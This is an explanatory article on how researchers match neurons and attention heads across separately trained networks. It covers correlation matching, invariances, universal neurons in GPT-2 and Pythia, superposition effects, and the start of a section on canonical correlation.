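# Similarity metrics for matching neurons and attention heads across neural networks

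## What is compared, and which differences should not count

A similarity metric for neural networks scores how similarly a part of one network and a part of another behave. Researchers use these metrics to learn whether separately trained networks developed the same working parts, such as whether a neuron that responds to French text in one language model has a counterpart in another. Much of the interest comes from interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their answers, because an explanation that took months to work out on one network is much more useful if it also holds for others.

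A neuron computes one number for each input, and its index is just its position in a list. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four image-recognition networks of the same design on the same photographs, varying only the seed, which sets the random starting point of training. The networks were nearly equal in accuracy, classifying between 58.65% and 58.84% of held-out photographs correctly. Yet there is no reason to expect neuron 17 of the first network to resemble neuron 17 of the second. If the first has a dog-ear detector at position 17, the second may have one at position 203, may spread the detection over several neurons, or may have no such detector.

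Networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared language models of five sizes, with ten seeds at each size. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, apart from two outlier runs. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next word. The smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, although each model had steadily improved at predicting text. When two networks' outputs differ, their internal activity must differ in at least one layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. So some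 parts of a network may well have no counterpart in one trained from another seed, and a useful similarity score must be able to come out low.

### The activation matrix

A component is any part of a network that can be compared on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head (explained below) or a whole layer. To compare two components, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and record the numbers each component produces. Each component's numbers form an activation matrix, a table with one row per input (an image or a token, which is a word or piece of a word) and one column for each number the component produces per input. A single neuron fills one column, and a layer of 4,000 neurons fills 4,000.

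The rows of two such tables line up because the inputs are the same, but the columns do not, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

In this toy example with made-up numbers, network A has two neurons. Neuron 1 fires on French words and neuron 2 fires on nouns. The activations of networks B, C and D are altered copies of A's. Each cell gives the activation of neuron 1, then of neuron 2.

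| Token | A | B: A reordered | C: A rotated | D: A with neuron 2 shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| et | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
| dog | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | −4, 3 | 0, 0.5 |
| chien | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | −1, 7 | 5, 0.5 |
| and | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Is B the same as A? Almost everyone would say yes. C and D are where people disagree.

### Permutation symmetry

The case for B rests on an exact fact about how layers compute. In the kind of layer that most networks contain, neuron $j$ takes the input vector $x$, weighs it by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The layer multiplies each result by that neuron's outgoing weights $a_j$ and adds everything up:

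$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Swapping neurons 3 and 8 in a layer, each with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, only reorders the terms that the next layer sums, so the network computes the same function on every input. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the random initialization determines which one a training run reaches.

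In some networks, neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream, but it doubles that neuron's column in the activation matrix. Li and colleagues chose correlation as their score partly because rescaling a neuron by a positive factor does not affect it.

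### Three grades of invariance

A similarity measure is invariant to a change in the activations if the change leaves its score the same. Choosing these invariances is the main decision in designing a measure, because it determines which differences between two networks count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure $m$ as invariant to a group of transformations if $m(R, R') = m(\varphi(R), \varphi'(R'))$ for all activation matrices $R$ and $R'$ and any transformations $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ from the group. Of the six groups it lists, three matter most here, and each contains the one before it.

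**Reordering the columns** changes $R$ to $RP$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix. A score that ignores only this reordering and each column's scale and average can be used to match one neuron with another. Such a score treats A and B as identical, but not A and C, because neither neuron of A has an exact partner in C. The French neuron of A correlates with the two neurons of C at 0.6 and 0.8, and the noun neuron correlates with them at −0.8 and 0.6.

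**Rotation.** The change is $R \mapsto RQ$ with $Q^{\top}Q = I$, which includes reflections and reorderings. It preserves distances and angles between inputs, so "et" and "chien" are exactly 5 apart in both A and C. This grade compares whole populations of neurons by which inputs they represent as similar. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that many different sets of single-neuron responses can produce the same geometry. A and C can therefore get a perfect score even if C has no French neuron.

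**Any invertible linear map.** These maps send $R$ to $RA$ for any invertible matrix $A$. They add uneven stretching, which can change both distances and angles. In D, "et" and "chien" are only 0.5 apart, but a score that ignores these maps still treats D as identical to A. Two layers match if a linear readout could extract the same information from both, however faint that information is in one of them.

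The broadest option is for a measure to ignore any invertible linear map $A$ applied to a layer's representation $R$. Raghu and colleagues argued for this when they introduced SVCCA (a layer-comparison score), on the grounds that the next layer begins with a linear map of its own. If $R$ becomes $RA$, the next weight matrix $W$ can become $A^{-1}W$, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

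Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reject scores that ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, such a score gives every full-rank activation matrix the same value, because some invertible map turns any one of these matrices into any other. They also object that these scores discard scale, which carries information. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different seeds tend to develop similar high-variance directions. A score that discards scale cannot distinguish two networks that agree on their highest-variance directions from two that agree only on their lowest-variance ones. Kornblith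 and colleagues therefore choose to ignore only rotation and uniform rescaling of the whole matrix.

Not everyone has followed them. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) starts from identifiability, or how far a model's outputs determine its internals, and finds invariance to linear maps the most natural choice from that perspective. It acknowledges that this need not be the right choice in general.

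The dispute is partly irrelevant to matching neurons. Raghu's argument concerns what the next layer could read, not whether training could have produced the altered activations. For neurons, training mostly could not have, because each neuron applies $\sigma$ to its own sum, and rotating the outputs of a nonlinear function is different from rotating its inputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parts of a network by which changes to them leave its function exactly unchanged. For neurons with the common GELU nonlinearity, only reordering does.

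Some function-preserving changes fall outside all three grades. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied tiny ReLU networks that solve XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Adding a neuron with zero outgoing weights, duplicating it and scaling up both copies leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, but the new neurons' activations can dominate the distances between inputs. Using such changes, they made two networks with exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated tables of input-to-input similarity, and two networks with different functions have highly correlated ones. A geometry score therefore can't be read directly as a measure of whether two networks compute the same function. These examples were constructed, and trained networks may not differ as much.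 The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes the geometry unique.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, and three of their parts come up again and again.

The residual stream is a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating this vector, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Li and Shen (2026) show algebraically in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that the rotation passes intact through RMSNorm, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size, and that models with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten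 exactly to allow the same rotation. Coordinate 17 of the residual stream is therefore even less comparable across seeds than neuron 17, because reordering the coordinates may not be enough to align them.

In practice, a measurement can easily pick up differences that should not count. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a standard statistical procedure that counts how many directions in a model's activations stand out from noise. The procedure estimates the noise by shuffling each column separately, so its result depends on the coordinate system. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates in a way that leaves the model's function unchanged. In a control run that only centred the data, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

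MLP neurons are the second part. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer reads $x$ from the residual stream, computes the sum $f(x)$ given earlier, and adds it, plus a constant vector, back to the stream. Neuron-matching studies of language models compare the neurons in these layers.

An attention head, the third part, moves information between tokens. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the stream separately, so heads can trade places within a layer just as neurons can. At position $t$ a head writes

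$$o_t = W_O \cdot \sum_s A_{ts} \cdot W_V \cdot x_s$$

The operations in the formula apply from right to left. For each position $s$ up to and including $t$, the head uses the matrix $W_V$ to compress the normalised residual-stream vector $x_s$ into a shorter value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages the value vectors with the weights $A_{ts}$, which sum to one over $s$, and $W_O$ expands the average to the full width of the stream. The head computes the weights with two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. It takes the dot product of $W_Q x_t$ and $W_K x_s$, rescales it, and normalises over $s$.

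This leaves three objects that one could compare between two heads:

- The attention pattern $A$ records where the head reads. Its rows and columns are token positions, which mean the same thing in every network that splits text the same way. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compare heads by their patterns for exactly this reason.
- The output comes in two forms. The inner output is the weighted average before $W_O$, and its coordinates are private to the head, since $W_V$ and $W_O$ can absorb any invertible change between them. The written output is $o_t$ itself, in the coordinates of that network's residual stream.
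- The weights are the four matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists the internal changes that leave a head's behaviour alone, and because of them it makes more sense to compare the products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ than the matrices one by one.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it moves. Two heads can share an attention pattern $A$ but write unrelated things, and a score based on $A$ alone would miss the difference. Patterns can also contain an attention sink. This token, usually the first in the text, draws very heavy attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the sink frequently gets the largest share of attention in 98% of heads.

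### Four notions of universality

"The two networks learned the same thing" can mean several things. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of universality, all matters of degree, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Functional universality means that the networks have the same input-output behaviour, such as making the same next-word predictions. Algorithmic universality means that they follow the same steps, such as using the same algorithm to sort a list. Representational universality means that they hold the same information somewhere in their activations, such as each word's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components in different networks specialise in the same computation, so that each network has its own French neuron or induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what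 came next).

Matching components is a question about implementation. Gurnee and colleagues ask this question about single neurons, and only 1–5% pass their threshold. SVCCA and CKA, the best-known scores for whole layers, address the third notion, so they can ignore rotations. Networks A and C in the toy table hold the same information about French and about nouns, and CKA would rate them identical, although neither neuron of A has an exact partner in C. The division is less clear for attention heads, because one head's output already fills 64 or more columns of an activation matrix, so a score built for layers applies to a single head without change.

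## Matching single neurons by the correlation of their activations

To find one neuron's counterpart, researchers usually score pairs of neurons by the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two columns of an activation matrix rise and fall together. For neuron $i$ of network A and neuron $j$ of network B it is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

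Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the two neurons' activations on the same inputs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A correlation of 1 means that one neuron's activations equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A correlation of −1 means the same with a negative multiplier. At 0, neither neuron's activations help predict the other's with a straight line.

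In the toy table, the French neuron of network A has activations 5, 0, 5, 0 on the four tokens, and the first neuron of network C has 3, −4, −1, 0. Subtracting each neuron's average gives (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5) and (3.5, −3.5, −0.5, 0.5). The products of matching entries add up to 15 and both vectors have length 5, so the correlation is 15/25, or 0.6.

Correlation ignores scale, which matters in practice. In one image network, Li and colleagues found a filter for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar filters in two other networks averaged about 27.

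Some studies match each neuron to the one with the highest positive correlation. Others use the highest absolute value, so a neuron that goes quiet exactly when another fires also counts as a match. Two such neurons carry the same information, but with a ReLU or GELU nonlinearity, flipping a neuron's sign changes what the network computes, unlike reordering the neurons. Positive correlation is therefore a more direct test of whether two neurons are the same component.

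### From correlations to pairs

Repeating the calculation for every neuron of A against every neuron of B fills a table of correlations. Here is a small one with made-up numbers:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Semi-matching pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B it correlates with most. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 has no match. The mean correlation is (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.6)/3 = 0.78. Starting from B instead gives a slightly different mean, 0.77, because B1 and B2 both match A1.

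One-to-one matching doesn't allow two neurons to share a match, and it selects the pairing with the highest total correlation. Matching A1 with B1, the best single pair in the table, leaves A2 with B2 at 0.3, for a total of 1.8. Matching A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 instead raises the total to 0.85 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.25 and the mean to 0.75. The mean can never exceed that of semi-matching, because forbidding shared matches only removes options.

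Semi-matching is useful for checking whether a neuron has a counterpart anywhere in the other network. One-to-one matching reorders all of network B's neurons, which is useful for aligning two networks, but it also pairs neurons that have no counterpart. A third rule, mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. In the table, this rule keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

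All of these rules pick the best of many candidates, which by itself pushes the scores up.

### Image networks: two verdicts

Li and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in 2015. Their four networks were based on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and had five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). A neuron in such a layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so its column in the activation matrix has one entry for each position in each image. Li and colleagues recorded activations over the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared filters only within the same layer.

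In conv1, the correlations under semi-matching ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner for most conv1 filters, especially the well-matched ones. Average agreement was highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4.

Correlation only detects linear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. This measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. They estimated it from 60,000 sampled activations per pair. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, so correlation does not seem to have missed much for single pairs.

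A filter with no good partner might still be a mixture of several filters in the other network. To check this, they predicted each filter of one network as a weighted sum of the filters of another. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so that only the most useful filters stayed in the sum. The table sets the prediction errors beside the share of filters without a good partner:

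| Layer | Filters | No match above 0.5 | Error with no penalty | Error with the heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a few filters of one network were enough to predict a filter of the other. In conv2, limiting each prediction to an average of 2.5 filters raised the error only from 0.372 to 0.392. In conv1, an average of 4.7 filters gave an error of 0.235. In conv4 and conv5, predictions that used all the filters were barely more accurate than those made under the heaviest sparsity penalty, and sometimes slightly less accurate. Li and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that the fitting procedure might be the cause. Their conclusions about mixtures therefore rest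 on the first two layers.

Li and colleagues also clustered filters from two networks together. In conv1, the smallest clusters mostly held one filter from each network. Larger clusters held several from each, such as four filters from one network and three from the other that all responded to green objects. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces but use different basis vectors. Networks A and C in the toy table are related in the same way, though here the relation is confined to small groups of neurons.

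Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of shared subspaces into an exact definition and reached a much gloomier verdict. Take a set $X$ of neurons in one network and a set $Y$ in the other, and write $z_x$ for the column of activations of neuron $x$. The two sets match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

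and if the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. The span of $z_Y$ contains every weighted sum of the columns in $Y$, so the condition requires that each neuron in either set be nearly a weighted sum of the neurons in the other.

The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest match. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all the neurons in both layers, remove any that the other layer's remaining neurons cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeat until no more can be removed. The fraction of neurons left is their overall similarity score. They also look for simple matches, which cannot be split into smaller matches. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron.

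They trained five networks per experiment, using the VGG and ResNet designs on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in those of the deeper networks. It was higher near the input, where each filter has few parameters, and near the output, where accurate networks must produce similar results. But even there they found very few small simple matches.

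The two studies used different networks, but much of their disagreement comes from the definitions. For two single neurons whose activations average zero, the distance in Wang's condition is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ as a fraction of the column's length. This distance is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so a pair needs a correlation of about 0.95 to match with a tolerance of 0.3. If the other layer accounts for three quarters of a neuron's variance, the neuron's correlation with the best weighted sum is 0.87, which a correlation study would treat as a good match. Its distance is 0.5, however, so it fails a tolerance of 0.3 and is removed from the set. Any neuron on the other side that needed it to be reconstructed may then be removed too.

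The two studies' findings are fairly similar once their different thresholds are taken into account. Both found the best agreement near the input, and 92% of the conv4 filters in Li's networks had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different things or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. Their near-zero scores rule out near-exact copies in most layers but are compatible with a lot of partial agreement.

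### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues extended neuron matching to transformers. They ran 100 million tokens of varied text through each of five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds, then correlated every MLP neuron of model a with every MLP neuron of models b to e, across all layers. GPT2-medium has 98,304 such neurons, so each pair of models requires about 9.7 billion correlations. They did the same for GPT2-small and for Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

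A high best correlation is not enough for them. They subtract what the neuron would have scored against a scrambled copy of the other model, and call the difference the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{ij}^{m} \;-\; \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

$M$ is the set of the four other models. The first maximum is ordinary semi-matching. For the second, they multiply each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and correlate neuron $i$ with the resulting mixtures.

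The baseline uses a rotated layer rather than random noise because rotation preserves practically all of the layer's information and the number of columns, while removing the division into individual neurons. If one of the random mixtures correlates with neuron $i$ as strongly as its best match does, then the match shows that the two layers share some broad signal, but the other model need not have a neuron dedicated to it. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a rotated baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6, while one with 0.8 and 0.7 has an excess of only 0.1. Subtracting the baseline also removes part of the advantage of choosing from many candidates, since both values are maxima over the same number of columns.

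Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they admit the threshold has no principled basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons meet this threshold, which is 1.27% of the total, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These shares are low for what should be the easiest case, comparing models that differ only in their random seeds.

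A universal neuron with a close counterpart in one of the four models tends to have one in all of them. Its highest correlation in the model where it matches best is, on average, only 0.105 above that in the model where it matches worst. Matched neurons also tend to be at similar depths, even though the search covered every layer.

Before the nonlinearity, a typical neuron's values follow a bell curve, while a universal neuron's values are mostly negative with rare large positive spikes, as one would expect from a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Universal neurons also have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so these neurons presumably reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty.

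To find out what the neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance on whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains. Most of the neurons they could explain fell into a few families:

| Family | What the neuron responds to | Where in GPT2-medium |
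|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it (18 of 26 letters) | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | The token just before, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | Place in the text, whatever the words | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread throughout |
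| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Japan or medical text | Not given |

In later layers, almost all universal neurons also raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar link between interpretability and matching. It gives each neuron an interpretability score, which is high if the neuron responds selectively to one kind of input, and compares the score with the neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another network. More interpretable neurons had higher correlations in all twelve comparisons among four image networks. The relationship also held among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, but more weakly.

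Universal neurons often come in groups of near-duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Semi-matching lets all 105 share a single partner, so the 1,253 universal neurons may not correspond to 1,253 separate features that both models learned. Gurnee and colleagues also found that very few of the near-duplicates have the same weights. Possible explanations they consider include that the duplicates agree on common inputs but differ on rare ones, and that the model averages several noisy detectors of the same thing.

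### Larger models

The gap between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium suggested that the share of universal neurons might shrink as models grow, but two sizes are weak evidence. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They aligned the activations by position in the text, because the families split text into tokens differently, and then correlated them over roughly 10 million tokens. They kept the pairs of neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours.

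The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share is about 40% as large. The rule for keeping a pair sets no minimum correlation, so the control experiments are important. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size, and the trend also vanished when Dravid and colleagues corrupted the alignment of the inputs.

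This only partly explains the GPT-2 numbers. GPT2-small has 36,864 neurons, and 4.16% of them is about 1,530, more than the 1,253 in the larger model. The count therefore fell from the smaller model to the larger one, whereas the counts in the 2026 study rose. However, the two studies count different things, and Gurnee and colleagues describe GPT2-small as an outlier.

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so it has to decide how cleanly to separate each one. Let the $r$-th most important feature have importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ be how cleanly some single neuron isolates it. The network maximises

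$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, as purifying an already clean feature helps little. At the optimum, features up to some rank $r_0$ get $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ and the rest get nothing. Putting this back into the budget shows that $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Only a cleanly isolated feature produces a neuron that another network is likely to reproduce, so the number of matches grows at the same rate. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

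The slow growth is a weak test because $\beta$ is free to fit the data. A second prediction, that matched neurons should become purer in larger models while the rest stay mixed, is more informative. Dravid and colleagues measured how much a neuron's output weights concentrate on a few tokens. The average concentration rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

They also took one matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B that fires on JavaScript and used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that is high only when a filter finds most of the right items and lets in few wrong ones. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random choice. This case study compares only one pair of neurons, so it is weak evidence of how typical such a gap is.

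### When universal neurons appear and what happens without them

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. It computed the same excess correlation on 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through).

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
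|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth had thus happened before the first measurement, and its exact timing is unknown. In the table, moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction roughly halves or doubles the headline share. The figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, because Nandan and colleagues classified neurons separately for each pair of models and then averaged the shares.

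More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, and lower and less steady in layers 3 to 5.

In their last experiment, they ablated universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured the loss (how badly the model predicts text) and the KL divergence (how far its predicted probabilities move from the original ones). Both rose substantially, and ablating neurons in the first layer had the largest effect. That would make sense if the first layer holds mostly unigram neurons, as it does in GPT2-medium, because ablating them removes information about the current word.

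Removing non-universal neurons changed very little, but this comparison is hard to trust. Nandan and colleagues describe the control as ablating all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, and it would be very surprising if removing them barely affected the model. They do not give the size of the control set. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, at least in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, so removing one takes away more output than removing an average neuron. A fair control would remove equally many non-universal neurons with equally large weights. Without that control, the experiment shows that universal neurons matter to the model's predictions but doesn't show that their universality is the reason.

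### Similar layers, different neurons

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, asked what happens when the networks differ in design. They compared the leading language models of the time: ELMo, a mostly recurrent model that reads text one word at a time, and the transformers BERT, GPT, GPT2 and XLNet. These models differ in size, training task and training data. Wu and colleagues ran them on the same newspaper text and scored every pair of layers at several levels:

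- **Neuron to neuron.** For each neuron in one layer, take the highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other layer, then average.
- **Neuron to layer.** Predict each neuron from all the neurons of the other layer by linear regression, measure the fit, then average.
- **Layer to layer.** Compare whole activation matrices with SVCCA, a weighted variant of it, or CKA.
- **Head to head.** For each attention head, find the head in the other layer with the most similar attention pattern, then average. They measured similarity by the distance between the two patterns, by their correlation, or by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
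- **All heads at once.** Put the attention weights of all the heads in a layer side by side as the columns of one matrix, and apply the layer scores to that.

The neuron-to-neuron scores were high within a model and low between models, but CKA showed considerable similarity between models. The regression score was the highest of all between models, partly because the best single neuron is one of the predictors, so the fit can't be worse than with that neuron alone. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures have similar representations but different individual neurons.

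The "neurons" that Wu and colleagues compared, however, are the coordinates of each layer's output vector. In a transformer, these are coordinates of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues matched. The residual stream can be rotated freely, so low scores between models are unsurprising. Within one model, each layer adds its result to the same running vector, so the coordinates stay largely the same from layer to layer. The architecture alone would therefore produce roughly the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, so the pattern is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

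Newer results also show weak matches between individual residual-stream coordinates. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median absolute correlation of only 0.14 between each coordinate and its best match in another language model. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that similar responses do recur along single coordinates in independently trained language models, but more weakly than in image networks.

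Wu and colleagues found the reverse of the neuron result for attention heads. Matching heads one by one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave higher similarity between models than comparing all the heads of a layer at once with CKA. Different models had individual heads that attended alike even though their full sets of heads differed. This may be partly because attention patterns do not depend on the residual stream's coordinate system.

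### What correlation misses

A low best correlation can mean that the other network never learned the feature, or that it learned the feature but stored it differently.

Two networks can share features and still have poorly correlated neurons if they spread those features over several neurons. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using each neuron for several features, which is called superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out the effect on matching scores. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, that a neuron in network A responds only to French, and that a neuron in network B responds equally to French, digits and the word "blue". Their correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. With $n$ features in the mixture it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four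 features lower it to 0.5. The excess correlation then cannot exceed 0.5 unless the rotated baseline is negative, even though both networks respond to French.

Correlations can also be low when neurons in both networks mix features. If neurons in A combine features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while neurons in B combine (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, then a neuron from A and a neuron from B share at most one feature and correlate at 0.5 at best, even though the two layers may represent all the same features.

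Longon and colleagues checked that this happens in trained networks, starting with tiny ones that had to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two seeds of the same network arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron's arrangement had a match score above 0.5 with any in the other network. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, which is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Matching those features instead of the neurons raised the scores sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two seeds had few features in common.

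In ImageNet networks, the same step improved matching at both depths tested in a vision transformer and at the deeper of two layers in a ResNet, but made it worse at the shallower ResNet layer. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the autoencoder may have created some of the agreement. Autoencoders can also disagree with each other. *SharedSAE* trained two on the same language model from different seeds, and their features matched at only 0.77. Comparing models with separately trained autoencoders therefore mixes this disagreement with any real difference between the models.

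A feature can also split across several neurons. Say network A has one neuron for French, while B has one for French nouns and another for all other French words. If French is a small part of the text and the two halves are equally common, each half correlates with A's neuron at about 0.7, although their sum would match it perfectly. Semi-matching from B to A matches both of B's neurons to A's French neuron, which hints at the split, but semi-matching from A to B finds only one of the halves.

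One-to-one matching does worst with splits, where two networks divide the same features among different numbers of neurons. Li and colleagues suspected such splits when they saw that one-to-one scores were often far below semi-matching scores wherever the two methods disagreed. If one network covers human faces with six filters and another with five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one, and the resulting low score looks just like that of a filter the other network never learned.

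*Soft Matching Distance* relaxes the rule by allowing a neuron's weight to be split among several partners, as long as every neuron in a network has the same total weight. It can therefore match layers of different widths. For two layers of equal width, however, the best soft matching is an ordinary one-to-one matching, so it does not help with the sixth face filter. To recover a split or spread-out feature, a score has to add neurons together before comparing them.

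## Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, compares weighted sums of neurons rather than individual neurons. Given two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, with each column's mean subtracted, it finds weights $w$ over the neurons of $X$ and $v$ over the neurons of $Y$ that maximize the correlation between the weighted sums $Xw$ and $Yv$. Each weighted sum is a direction in its layer's activation space, and the correlation between the two is the first canonical correlation.

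The search then repeats, but each new direction must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer. It ends when the smaller layer has no directions left, so layers of 300 and 500 neurons have 300 canonical correlations.

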